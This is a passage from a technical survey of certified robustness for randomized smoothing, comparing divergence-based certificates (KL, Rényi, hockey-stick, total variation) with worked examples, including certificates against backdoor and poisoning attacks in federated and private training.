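For p = 0.9 and a runner-up probability p_B = 0.1, the threshold is 0.511. The attack in the three-outcome example has KL divergence 0.275, which is below this threshold, so the certificate succeeds. If the measured p_B were 0.05 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.746.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies this condition to federated learning, in which many clients train a model together without sharing their data. Some clients may submit updates trained on backdoored examples. After each round, the central server clips the model's weights to norm ρ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For the certificate, smoothing then applies to the final model's weights instead of its input.

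The data-processing inequality also applies to the rounds after the attack. Each round applies the same random procedure to poisoned weights as to clean ones, so the KL divergence between the two cannot grow. With the clipping and noise, the bound is multiplied by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 each round. When ρ = σ, this factor is 0.68, so about 2% of the original bound remains after ten clean rounds. Xie and colleagues compare the remaining bound with the threshold above, which is 0.316 for p = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1. Their proof assumes a smooth, convex training loss, which deep networks do not have, and their experiments used logistic regression.

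### Rényi divergence and the choice of order

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had already built a certificate of this kind from Rényi divergence. They ask how large the Rényi divergence between two sets of class probabilities must be if their most likely classes differ. The answer uses a generalised mean of the top two probabilities,

M = ( (p^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2 )^(1/(1−α)).

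Any attack that changes the prediction must have a Rényi divergence of order α of at least −log(1 − p − p_B + 2M). As α approaches 1, M approaches √(p·p_B), and the bound becomes the KL threshold.

For Gaussian noise, substituting the divergence αr²/(2σ²) gives the condition

r² < −(2σ²/α) · log(1 − p − p_B + 2M).

The condition is valid for every α > 1, so Li and colleagues take the largest radius over all orders. Raising α lowers M, which raises the threshold, but it also raises the divergence of the attack. For p = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.511 near α = 1 to 0.799 at α = 1.5 and 1.022 at α = 2. The best order is close to 1.5. With σ = 1, it gives a radius of 1.03, slightly more than the 1.01 from KL and well below the exact 1.28.

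Laplace noise behaves differently. Here the best choice is to let α grow without limit. The Rényi divergence of an ℓ1 attack of size r then tends to r/b, where b is the scale of the noise, and the threshold tends to −log(1 − p + p_B). The certified radius is

r = −b log(1 − p + p_B).

When p_B = 1 − p, this radius equals −b log(2(1 − p)). Zhang and colleagues obtain the same radius from their dual, and it is exact.

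When p_B is smaller than 1 − p, the formula can give a smaller radius than the Neyman–Pearson calculation. For b = 1, p = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the two radii are 1.897 and 1.956. Infinite-order Rényi divergence only limits the factor by which an event's probability can grow, which here is at most e^(r/b). The formula lets the combined probability of all classes other than the top one grow by this full factor. At a radius of 1.897, however, the region where the likelihood ratio reaches its maximum has clean probability 0.075, which is too small to contain the 0.1 that belongs to those classes.

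### What a single divergence leaves out

In the three-outcome example, we know every divergence exactly, so any gap between the bound and the true worst case comes from the relaxation. The table below gives bounds on the top class's probability under attack when p is the only measurement. In this case, we merge all the other classes, and the program has a single unknown.

| Divergence | Bound at p = 0.9 | Bound at p = 0.75 |
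|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | 0.593 | 0.393 |
| Total variation | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| KL | 0.621 | 0.399 |
| χ² | 0.662 | 0.406 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.732 | 0.389 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| Exact worst case | 0.750 | 0.450 |

At p = 0.9, the exact worst classifier assigns a, b and half of c to the top class, and the attack lowers the top class's probability from 0.9 to 0.75. The KL divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.75, 0.25) is 0.092, a third of the attack's total of 0.275. The rest comes from changes within the classes, mainly the shift of probability from a to c within the top class, and doesn't help the runner-up. The KL bound is loose because the relaxation allows an imaginary attacker to use the whole 0.275 to move probability out of the top class. That attacker multiplies the probability of every top-class input by 0.69 and that of the other half of c by 3.79.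 No real attack here does this, since the true likelihood ratio is the same on both halves of c.

Infinite-order Rényi divergence is the best choice at p = 0.9 and the worst at p = 0.75, where total variation is exact. An identity that Rose and Oprea include in their background on divergences explains the reversal. For a smooth generator, an f-divergence is a weighted total of hockey-stick divergences over all orders:

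D_f(ν′‖ν) = ∫ f″(β) · HS_β(ν′‖ν) dβ,

where HS_β is the hockey-stick divergence in the form from the first table. KL has weight 1/β and χ² has constant weight 2. The Hellinger divergence of order α has weight αβ^(α−2), which favours high orders more and more as α grows. Total variation is the hockey-stick divergence of order 1 and contains nothing else.

The exact bound for a given p depends on only one order, the likelihood ratio at which the filling rule stops. That ratio is 2.5 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 0.75. A divergence that averages over many orders doesn't determine the value at that order, so the certificate must use the worst value consistent with the average.

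### The hockey-stick bound in three notations

Using the right hockey-stick divergence directly avoids this averaging. The functional-optimization dual already has this form. With its multiplier λ written as β, it guarantees the top class a probability of at least

1 − β(1 − p) − H(β)

for every β ≥ 0. As before, H(β) is the largest value of ν′(A) − βν(A) over all events A and all allowed attacks, without the subtraction of (1 − β)₊.

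Differential privacy leads to the same bound. Its privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest number for which ν(A) ≤ e^ε ν′(A) + δ(ε) holds for every event A and every allowed attack. If A is the event that the base classifier returns the top class, rearranging gives ν′(A) ≥ e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) builds its certificates from this expression. Setting λ = e^(−ε) makes λδ(ε) equal to the largest discrepancy over the allowed attacks, so the bound is again λp minus that discrepancy.

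| Starting point | Bound, to be maximised | Three-outcome example, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional optimization | λp − sup ∫(λν − ν′)₊ | 2.5 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.75 |
| Hockey-stick divergence | 1 − β(1 − p) − H(β) | 1 − 2.5 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.75 |
| Privacy profile | e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)) | 2.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.75 |

The last row has ε = −log 2.5, or about −0.92. Privacy guarantees are normally stated only for ε ≥ 0, and maximising over only those values would give a bound of 0.60 here. The profile is also defined for negative ε, where the reversal rule for hockey-stick divergences gives its values from those at positive ε with ν and ν′ swapped.

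Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees resemble those of Dvijotham and colleagues. They argue that the earlier work could not draw on existing privacy analyses of training procedures because it lacked the link to privacy.

### Two orders are enough

A runner-up with its own measured bound again gets its own order, and its attacked probability is at most β_b·p_B + H(β_b). The top class therefore leads by at least

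1 − β_a(1 − p) − H(β_a) − β_b·p_B − H(β_b).

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that two hockey-stick constraints are enough to recover the optimal information-limited certificate. One picks the two orders that maximise this expression, imposes only the constraints at those orders, and solves the three-number program.

Suppose that in the three-outcome example p = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1. At order 1, the top class keeps at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. At order 2.5, where H is zero, the runner-up reaches at most 0.25, so the prediction is safe by a margin of 0.05. Using one order for both classes gives a margin of at best 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so certification fails.

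The better order for the top class is never larger than the one for the runner-up, because the worst classifier gives the top class the inputs with the lowest likelihood ratios and the runner-up those with the highest. Rose and Oprea reverse this constraint when they restate the theorem, and in this example their version would miss the certificate. Searching over both orders without a constraint avoids the problem, since every pair of orders gives a valid bound.

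The theorem's claim of optimality also needs a condition that their restatement omits. H(β) may come from different attacks at different orders, as in the earlier example with attacks A and B, where even imposing the constraints at all orders together gives only 0.475 instead of the true 0.55. The bound is guaranteed to be optimal if one attack is worst at every order, as in the equality condition of Zhang and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues reduce the loss by splitting the threat model into parts, computing a privacy profile for each, and taking the lowest of the resulting bounds. Putting A and B in separate parts would give the exact 0.55.

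Finding H(β) is the difficult part in practice. Yang and colleagues describe the constraint set with all hockey-stick divergences as tight but infeasible to use, and they report that the method used these divergences only for Gaussian noise. KL and Rényi divergences are easier to compute for a broad class of noise, but someone still has to derive by hand, for each noise distribution and divergence, a ball large enough to contain every attack. For a general noise distribution, one must therefore often choose between a looser bound that can be calculated and an exact bound that requires the same difficult integral as the functional-optimization dual.

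## How much is lost against the exact Neyman–Pearson bound?

A certificate based on an easily calculated divergence usually gives a smaller radius than the exact bound. Two classes with Gaussian noise at σ = 1 are a good test case for measuring this loss, because the exact ℓ2 radius is Φ⁻¹(p) and all the common divergences have formulas.

### Gaussian radii, one divergence at a time

With two classes, an attack must push the top class's probability from p down to 1/2 before the prediction can change. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the attacked and the clean noise must then be at least the divergence between (1/2, 1/2) and (p, q), where q = 1 − p. The certified radius is the attack length r at which these two divergences are equal. KL appears twice in the table because it is not symmetric. KL(ν′‖ν) averages the log-likelihood ratio under the attacked noise, and KL(ν‖ν′)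 averages it under the clean noise.

| Divergence | Value for Gaussian noise moved by r | Least value that can change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2Φ(r/2) − 1 | p − 1/2 |
| KL(ν′‖ν) | r²/2 | −½ log(4pq) |
| χ² | exp(r²) − 1 | 1/(4pq) − 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − exp(−r²/8) | 1 − (√p + √q)/√2 |
| KL(ν‖ν′) | r²/2 | log 2 + p log p + q log q |
| Rényi, order α | αr²/2 | (1/(α − 1)) · log( 2^(−α) · (p^(1−α) + q^(1−α)) ) |

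For p = 0.9, the total variation equation is 2Φ(r/2) − 1 = 0.4, so r/2 = Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.524 and r = 1.049. The KL(ν′‖ν) equation becomes r² = −log(0.36) = 1.022, so r = 1.011. The χ² equation also rearranges to r² = −log(0.36).

The next table gives the radii calculated from these equations. The last column uses the highest lower bound on p that 100,000 samples can give at 99.9% confidence.

| Certificate | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.99993 |
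|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.253 | 1.282 | 2.326 | 3.811 |
| Total variation | 0.251 | 1.049 | 1.318 | 1.349 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.202 | 1.032 | 1.908 | 3.225 |
| KL(ν′‖ν) and χ² | 0.202 | 1.011 | 1.797 | 2.863 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.202 | 0.945 | 1.431 | 1.645 |
| KL(ν‖ν′) | 0.201 | 0.858 | 1.129 | 1.177 |

Rényi divergence certifies between 80% and 85% of the exact radius in every column. This fraction varies more for the other divergences. Total variation, for example, certifies almost the exact radius at p = 0.6 but barely a third of it at p = 0.99993.

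A looser bound requires the base classifier to be right on more of the noisy copies. To certify a radius of 1, the exact bound requires p above 0.841, so the classifier can be wrong on almost 16% of the copies. The threshold rises to 0.883 with total variation, 0.893 with the best Rényi order, 0.898 with KL(ν′‖ν), 0.915 with squared Hellinger and 0.952 with KL(ν‖ν′).

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) makes a similar comparison, but errors in two formulas change its results. Hayes gives the KL divergence between two Gaussians as r²/σ², twice the correct r²/(2σ²). This makes the KL radius too small by a factor of √2, and Hayes therefore ranks both χ² and squared Hellinger above KL. With the correct value, KL ties with χ² for two classes and beats squared Hellinger. The printed total variation formula gives 2σΦ⁻¹(p) for two classes,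 which is twice the exact radius, so it cannot be a valid certificate. Halving the term that contains the difference between the two class probabilities corrects the formula. Hayes's finding that the best Rényi order beats χ² is still correct.

KL and χ² no longer give the same radius when the runner-up class has its own measured bound. For p = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, KL gives 1.221 and χ² gives 1.196. The best Rényi order gives 1.249, and the exact radius is 1.463.

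### Why the ranking changes

At the certified radius, a single hockey-stick order, exp(Φ⁻¹(p)²/2), determines the exact bound. This order is 1.03 at p = 0.6, 2.27 at p = 0.9, 15 at p = 0.99 and about 1,430 at p = 0.99993.

We can check the figure for p = 0.9 by setting β = 2.27 and r = 1.282, which gives a hockey-stick divergence of H(β) = 0.273 and β(1 − p) = 0.227. The guaranteed probability of the top class is therefore 1 − 0.227 − 0.273 = 0.5, which is the threshold for certification.

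Total variation, which uses order 1, works well at p = 0.6 because 1 is close to the best order, but it falls behind as the best order increases. The order need not be precise, though. At p = 0.9, a single hockey-stick divergence gives a radius of 1.220 at order 1.5, 1.275 at order 2 and 1.248 at order 3, all well above the best Rényi result. The radius drops to 1.106 at order 4, and from order 5 onwards the term β(1 − p) alone uses up the whole margin.

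Total variation cannot certify a radius above 1.349σ, however large p is. Even if the base classifier never errs under the clean noise, the certificate requires a total variation distance below 1/2, and two Gaussians 1.349σ apart are at a distance of 1/2. This limit arises because the relaxation lets a hypothetical attacker move half of the probability onto noisy inputs that were almost impossible before the attack. The resulting total variation distance is 1/2, no matter how improbable those inputs were. A real attacker who shifts the Gaussian by 1.349σ cannot do this, since inputs that were extremely rare under ν remain rare under ν′.

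Whether another divergence has such a ceiling depends on its generator f. As p approaches 1, the divergence needed to change the prediction approaches f(1/2) plus half the limit of f(u)/u for large u. If that limit is finite, the certified radius has a ceiling, which is 1.665σ for squared Hellinger and 1.177σ for KL(ν‖ν′). For KL(ν′‖ν) and χ², f(u) grows faster than u, so the divergence needed to make a rare event common grows without bound as the event gets rarer, and the radius has no ceiling.

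Near p = 1/2, every Rényi order gives a radius of about 2(p − 1/2), which is about 80% of the exact radius of √(2π)(p − 1/2), or about 2.51(p − 1/2). At higher p, the Rényi certificate gives a larger share of the exact radius because one can adjust the order. The best order falls from about 1.46 at p = 0.9 to 1.31 at p = 0.99993.

### A different noise favours a different divergence

The ranking for Gaussian noise does not hold for Laplace or uniform noise. The next table compares certificates for p = 0.9, with ℓ2 attacks for Gaussian noise and ℓ1 attacks for the other two.

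| Certificate | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Laplace, b = 1 | Uniform, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.282 | 1.609 | 0.800 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0 | 1.609 | 0 |
| KL(ν′‖ν) | 1.011 | 1.214 | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.945 | 1.099 | 0.211 |
| Total variation | 1.049 | 1.022 | 0.800 |

For Laplace noise, moving the worst coordinate by r gives a KL divergence of r + e^(−r) − 1 and a total variation distance of 1 − e^(−r/2). Setting these equal to the thresholds 0.511 and 0.4 gives the radii 1.214 and 1.022. The infinite-order formula of Li and colleagues matches the exact bound here, because at the certified radius the region where the likelihood ratio reaches its maximum has clean probability exactly 1 − p. The other class can occupy this region, so the worst case assumed by the relaxation can actually occur.

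Gaussian likelihood ratios have no maximum, so infinite-order Rényi divergence is infinite for every attack and certifies nothing.

Under uniform noise, the clean and attacked distributions have the same density wherever they overlap. Rose and Oprea prove that in such cases every f-divergence is a fixed multiple of the total variation distance, and that the hockey-stick divergence is the same at every order from 1 upwards. Total variation alone therefore gives the exact bound. For γ = 1, the distance is r/2, so the condition r/2 < 0.4 gives a radius of 0.8.

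For uniform noise, squared Hellinger divergence has the same value as total variation, r/2, but it certifies a radius of only 0.211. The three-number program constrains the attacked distribution only to a squared Hellinger ball, which also contains distributions that keep all the probability on the original cube and reweight it. Reweighting can change the class probabilities by the same amount as moving part of the noise outside the cube, with a much smaller squared Hellinger divergence. The certified radius can therefore be much smaller than the exact bound even when the divergence is known exactly.

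### Covering several attacks with one profile

Even exact hockey-stick divergences can give a loose certificate when different attacks are worst at different orders, as in the earlier example with attacks A and B.

Saxena and colleagues analyse this problem in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* for attackers who add records to a training set or remove them from it. Each training step includes each record with probability γ, limits the length of its contribution to the update, and adds Gaussian noise. They plot the guarantee for 100 changes, with γ = 0.00256 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05 times the limit on a record's contribution. They compute a guarantee for each split of the 100 changes into additions and removals, then take the lowest. The result is strictly better than the guarantee from one profile covering all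 the splits.

One can calculate the gain for a single training step. The noise is so small that one can tell from the noisy update whether the step drew any changed record. With 100 changed records, the step draws none of them with probability (1 − 0.00256)^100 = 0.774.

If the attacker adds 100 records, the worst classifier assigns the top class only to updates without an added record, so the class keeps probability 0.774p. If the attacker removes 100 records, the worst classifier assigns the top class first to updates that depend on a removed record, since those disappear after the attack. This leaves the class with probability 1 − (1 − p)/0.774. Attacks that mix additions and removals never do better than the stronger of these two.

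When p = 0.7, the top class keeps a probability of at least 0.542 against additions and 0.612 against removals, so the prediction is safe. A single profile for both cases guarantees only p − 0.226 = 0.474, which is too low for certification. The best multiplier λ is 0.774 for additions and 1.292 for removals, while the best shared value is 1. Handling additions and removals separately lowers the p needed for certification from 0.726 to 0.646.

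The gain depends heavily on the setting. In their experiments, Saxena and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 3, which is 60 times as large. They observe that the training step then behaves much like plain Gaussian noise, for which one attack is worst at every order. Splitting the attacks is still valid there but should help much less. Splitting requires one certificate calculation per case, so R changes require R + 1 calculations.

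### Bounding a divergence instead of computing it

All the radii so far assume that the divergence is known exactly. For complicated noise, we often have only an upper bound, and any slack in that bound enlarges the ball and further weakens the certificate.

Suppose a noisy input contains the attacker's change with probability 1/2, as can happen when random subsampling determines whether a poisoned record is included. In either case, the procedure adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and the change has length 1. The attacked distribution is then an even mixture of the original Gaussian and the shifted one. A standard bound averages the divergences of the two cases. For χ² these are 0 and e − 1 ≈ 1.718, so the bound is 0.859. The true χ² divergence is only 0.430, because mixing halves the distance of the likelihood ratio from 1, and χ² averages the square of that distance.

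In this example, the exact certificate needs p above 0.691. Using the χ² ball with the true divergence raises the requirement to 0.774, and replacing the true divergence with the averaged bound adds a second loss, raising it to 0.840. With total variation, the averaged bound happens to equal the true value, so the requirement stays at 0.691.

Rose and Oprea use this averaging to handle mixtures with very many components, and they identify exactly what is lost. The averaged value is the divergence one would get if each noisy output were labeled with the component that produced it. Discarding the label can only make the clean and attacked distributions harder to tell apart, so the true divergence is no larger than the averaged value. If the component can already be identified from the output, the label adds nothing and the bound is exact. This is the case when subsampling a training set without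 adding noise, provided all the original and corrupted records are different, because the sample shows which records were drawn. If the training set contains duplicates, the bound is still valid but may not be exact.

Adding noise to the records usually hides which ones were sampled, so the averaged bound may be loose. Rose and Oprea show that this affects BagFlip, an earlier defence that subsamples the training data and randomly flips features and labels. Its published certificate is exact for a learner that sees the component labels, but the learners BagFlip trains do not see them, so they may be more robust than certified.

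A loose formula can have the same effect without any mixture. For Laplace noise, Hayes uses r/b as the KL divergence for a shift of r, omitting the negative term e^(−r/b) − 1. The resulting certificate is sound, but for b = 1 and p = 0.9 its radius is 0.511 instead of 1.214. Hayes reports that these ℓ1 certificates are slightly weaker than those of Lecuyer and colleagues, whose formula gives 1.099 in this case. The true KL divergence would have made them slightly stronger than Lecuyer's.

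### The loss from finite sampling

Sampling error reduces the radius of both exact and relaxed certificates, since both start from the same lower bound on p. The effect is small with 100,000 samples, where a 90.3% vote share gives a bound of 0.900. With only 1,000 samples, the same vote share gives a bound of about 0.87, which reduces the exact Gaussian radius from 1.28 to 1.13 and the KL radius from 1.01 to 0.89.

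Small samples matter most when randomness enters during training, because each sample then requires training a new network. Rose and Oprea train 1,000 networks for the CIFAR-10 image dataset. At that sample size, the sampling loss in the Gaussian example is more than half as large as the loss from replacing the exact bound with KL. More samples would reduce the sampling loss but not the loss from using KL.

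### Is a loose divergence worth accepting?

The main argument for Rényi and KL divergences is that they add exactly over independent components. For total variation and hockey-stick values at fixed orders, equally simple formulas give only upper bounds, which can be very loose.

If an attacker moves each of 100 independent Gaussian components with σ = 1 by 0.1, the total shift has length 1 and the true total variation distance is 0.383. The total variation distance for each component is 0.040, and the product formula that Rose and Oprea list combines these into an upper bound of 1 − (1 − 0.040)^100, or about 0.98, which is too large to certify any prediction. The KL divergences, 0.005 per component, add up to exactly 0.5, so KL can certify any prediction with p above 0.898. The exact bound requires p above 0.841, so the KL certificate is usable but not tight.

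Simple formulas also avoid the sampling margin required when a discrepancy is estimated by simulation. When the exact calculation is infeasible, a certificate with four fifths of the possible radius is much better than none. But simple formulas can still contain mistakes, as Hayes's total variation formula does.

One can now often compute the hockey-stick curve numerically. Rose and Oprea give closed formulas for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and random flips, and use numerical integration for Laplace noise. For independent components, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add, so one can compute the whole curve from the distribution of their sum and no longer needs the crude product bound. Saxena and colleagues do this with Google's differential privacy library, which divides the range of log-likelihood ratios into small intervals and returns an upper bound on the true curve. This makes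 the certificate slightly looser but keeps it valid.

The numerical approach also suggests that Rényi divergences lose less information than their radii imply. For a single Gaussian attack, the Rényi values at all orders together determine the distribution of the likelihood ratio, and therefore the exact bound. Information is lost because the usual certificate uses each order separately and keeps the best result. With two classes, imposing the constraints for all orders at once in the three-number program gives the same result as keeping the best single order, because the program has only one unknown and the strictest constraint determines the answer.

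Rose and Oprea recommend hockey-stick divergences wherever they are available, and Rényi divergences of all orders elsewhere. They see little reason to compute the other smooth divergences separately, because the Rényi values already determine them. Looser bounds still have a role, because numerical methods need either a known distribution of likelihood ratios for each component or a known pair of distributions that is at least as bad as every allowed attack. Without either, more computation does not help, and one has to use whatever divergence bound can be proved.

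## What is gained by measuring more than the top class probabilities?

The Neyman–Pearson bound is tight only given the quantities that were measured. Each further measurement adds a constraint to the search over base classifiers, which can raise but not lower the minimum. It seems the minimum could often be higher, since most of the predictions that Cohen and colleagues attacked at 1.5 times the certified radius did not change, although some of those attacks may have been too weak.

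### The full-information theorem

Most networks output scores as well as labels. Let ψ(z) be the top class's score minus a rival's score on the noisy input z. If the smoothed classifier averages scores instead of counting votes, the top class stays ahead of that rival as long as E_ν′[ψ], the mean of ψ under noise around the attacked input, is positive. Dvijotham and colleagues bound this mean using the whole distribution of ψ under noise around the clean input.

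As Rose and Oprea restate the theorem, the attacker may use any distribution ν′ that satisfies D_fᵢ(ν′‖ν) ≤ τᵢ for a list of f-divergences. Choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each divergence and add up the generators to get f_λ = Σ λᵢfᵢ. The convex conjugate of f_λ is

f_λ*(u) = the largest value of uv − f_λ(v) over v ≥ 0.

Then, for every choice of the multipliers and of a further real number κ,

E_ν′[ψ] ≥ κ − Σ λᵢτᵢ − E_ν[ f_λ*(κ − ψ) ].

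To prove the bound, let v be the likelihood ratio ν′/ν at a noisy input. By the definition of the conjugate, (κ − ψ)v − f_λ(v) is at most f_λ*(κ − ψ). The bound follows from averaging both sides under ν and rearranging, because v averages to 1, ψv averages to the attacked mean of ψ, and f_λ(v) averages to at most Σ λᵢτᵢ. The number κ is the multiplier for the constraint that the attacked probabilities add up to 1.

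Conversely, the theorem shows that if the best choice of λ and κ gives a negative value, the mean of ψ is negative under some distribution in the ball. The certificate is therefore exact for the ball and this ψ, and any looseness again comes from the ball.

For KL divergence, f_λ(v) = λv log v. The expression uv − λv log v is largest at v = exp(u/λ − 1), so the conjugate is λ exp(u/λ − 1). Substituting this and maximising over κ gives κ = λ(1 − log E_ν[exp(−ψ/λ)]), and the bound becomes

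E_ν′[ψ] ≥ sup over λ > 0 of { −λτ − λ log E_ν[exp(−ψ/λ)] }.

The exponential gives most weight to noisy inputs with low scores, which are the inputs an attacker would like to make more common.

Three two-class base classifiers can have the same mean margin, 0.8, but different bounds. The first has a margin of 0.8 on every noisy input. Its expectation is exp(−0.8/λ), so the bound is 0.8 − λτ. Letting λ shrink to zero gives 0.8 for every τ, because reweighting the noise cannot lower a constant margin. The third outputs only +1 or −1, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its best λ is 2/log 9, or 0.91, and its bound is positive only when τ < −log 0.6 = 0.511. The second lies between the other two. The table gives the ℓ2 radii for Gaussian noise with σ = 1.

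| Margin under the clean noise | KL, mean only | KL, full information | Exact for this score distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 always | 1.011 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.9 on 90% of inputs, −0.1 on 10% | 1.011 | 1.875 | 2.563 |
| +1 on 90% of inputs, −1 on 10% | 1.011 | 1.011 | 1.282 |

In the middle row, the KL certificate exceeds 1.282, the exact radius when only the mean is known, so the extra information outweighs the looseness of the ball. In the last row, that information adds nothing, because a classifier that outputs only labels has no score distribution beyond its class probabilities, which the three-number program already uses.

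### Bounding the exponential from samples

The expectation E_ν[exp(−ψ/λ)] is unknown, and the certificate needs an upper confidence bound on it. One can fix λ using a small first batch, then draw n fresh samples. Since ψ lies between −1 and 1, the exponential lies between exp(−1/λ) and exp(1/λ), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, adds a margin of

(exp(1/λ) − exp(−1/λ)) · √(log(1/η)/(2n))

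with failure probability η. For the last classifier in the table, with n = 100,000 and η = 0.001, the margin is 0.016. It lowers the threshold for τ from 0.511 to 0.485 and the radius from 1.011 to 0.985.

Small values of λ require many more samples. At λ = 0.1, the exponential can reach 22,026 and the margin is about 129, which makes the bound useless. The constant classifier needs λ close to zero for its unlimited radius, so with this method 100,000 samples certify a radius of only 1.79. The samples can't rule out a rare set of noisy inputs with very low scores, and an attack might make that set common.

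Dvijotham and colleagues tested their framework on several image classification tasks and one audio task, and reported improvements in either computation time or certified robustness. The gains over existing certificates were slight.

### The distribution of confidence scores

In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) add the score distribution to the exact search instead of to a divergence ball, mainly to certify confidence. A majority vote counts a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99, and they found that an image's certified radius was only weakly related to the network's confidence in it. They therefore average the scores and find the radius within which the average must stay above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1/2, the certificate also guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within that radius.

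Let f(z) be the top class's score, between 0 and 1. For a list of levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n, the new constraints require f to be at least s_j with probability at least p_j under ν. For any classifier that meets them, the attacked average is at least

s₁·P_ν′(f ≥ s₁) + (s₂ − s₁)·P_ν′(f ≥ s₂) + … + (s_n − s_{n−1})·P_ν′(f ≥ s_n).

Each term contains the probability of a single event, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma bounds each one separately. For Gaussian noise, P_ν′(f ≥ s_j) is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − r/σ). One classifier attains all these minima at once. Its score falls in steps along the direction of the attack, and parallel planes separate the steps. The bound is therefore exact for the measured levels. Kumar and colleagues point out that their version of the lemma does not depend on the shape of the noise, so the same argument works for other distributions.

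The motivating example is a classifier that gives the top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy input. If only the mean score is known, the worst case is a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the noise and 0 on the rest, and the certified radius is just 0.126σ. If the full distribution of scores is known, the radius is infinite.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with 100,000 samples per image. The reported certified accuracy was significantly higher than with the mean-only bound, for example at radius 0.25. Certifying the average margin, which is the average over noisy inputs of the top class's score minus the highest other score, gave slightly better results than certifying the top-class score. A positive average margin also protects the prediction against all other classes in a single calculation.

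However, the baseline in these comparisons keeps only the average of the scores and discards their distribution. An ordinary majority vote is often stronger. The next table compares the three for σ = 1, with all probabilities known exactly.

| Top class's score | Mean score only | Score distribution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 always | 0.126 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.95 on 90% of inputs, 0.45 on 10% | 1.282 | 2.563 | 1.282 |
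| 0.9 on 60%, 0.6 on 30%, 0.2 on 10% | 0.643 | 1.052 | 1.282 |

The base classifiers in the last two rows are right equally often. Scores help in the second row because the classifier is confident when it is right and its errors are by narrow margins. In the third row, the classifier is confident when it is wrong and often unconfident when it is right, so averaging the scores gives a smaller radius than counting votes.

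Majority voting gains a further advantage when probabilities are estimated from samples. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution at once, so the levels can be chosen after looking at the scores. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the error is at most 0.0062 at every level. This margin is wide for probabilities near 1, where the Clopper–Pearson bound for a single proportion is off by only 0.00007. For the classifier that always scores 0.55, the certified radius from samples is 1.17σ with the score distribution and 3.81σ with a majority vote.

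### The gradient of the smoothed output

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses both the class probability at x and other local properties of the smoothed output, such as its gradient. It certifies only the inputs that are safe for every classifier matching these measurements.

For Gaussian noise, the gradient is itself an average over noisy inputs, E_ν[(z − x)f(z)]/σ². It is linear in f, so it fits directly into the functional-optimization problem:

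minimise E_ν′[f] subject to E_ν[f] = p and E_ν[(z − x)f(z)] = σ²g,

where g is the measured gradient. The new constraint brings its own vector of multipliers, μ. The worst classifier now assigns the top class wherever ν′/ν is below λ + μᵀ(z − x), instead of below a constant.

Along the direction of steepest descent, the likelihood ratio is an exponential curve and the new threshold is a straight line. The curve lies below the line on an interval, so the worst classifier assigns the top class to a slab between two parallel planes. Without the gradient measurement, the worst classifier assigns the top class to everything on one side of a single plane. This one-sided classifier has the steepest gradient possible for its p, which has length 0.175 when p = 0.9 and σ = 1. A shorter measured gradient rules out the one-sided classifier, so the certified radius grows.

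The most favourable measurement is a gradient of zero, for which the slab is centred on x. This case limits how much gradient information can add to the Gaussian radius.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius from p alone | 0.253 | 1.282 | 2.326 | 3.811 |
| Radius if the gradient is zero | 0.680 | 1.644 | 2.576 | 3.979 |

At p = 0.9, the radius can grow by at most 28%. A gradient half as long as the maximum gives a radius of 1.43, a gain of 12%. The possible gain is large for uncertain predictions and shrinks to 4% for the most certain ones. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, by Levine and colleagues (2020), also obtains larger radii from derivative information.

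The gain is much greater for the whole set of safe inputs than for the largest safe ball. If the measured gradient has the maximum length, the base classifier must have a single flat boundary, so the smoothed prediction is known everywhere and all inputs on the original input's side are safe. The radius is still only 1.282 because the boundary is that close in one direction. The main argument of *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* is that existing certificates give nearly optimal radii, but the total region they certify can be arbitrarily small compared with the optimal one.

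Estimating the gradient is harder than estimating p. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values and σ = 1, a direct average over 100,000 noisy copies has a typical error of length 0.37 at p = 0.9, even after subtracting p from f to reduce the variance. That is twice the length of the longest possible gradient. But the radius depends only on the gradient's length. The dot product of gradient estimates from two separate batches estimates the squared length with a standard error of about 0.0007, compared with a maximum squared length of 0.031. Certification requires an upper confidence bound on the length, because a longer gradient means a smaller radius.

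Higher derivatives would narrow the search further. In principle, all the derivatives at x determine a Gaussian-smoothed output everywhere. But for an ImageNet image, the second derivatives alone form a matrix with more than 22 billion entries.

### The class probability under a second noise

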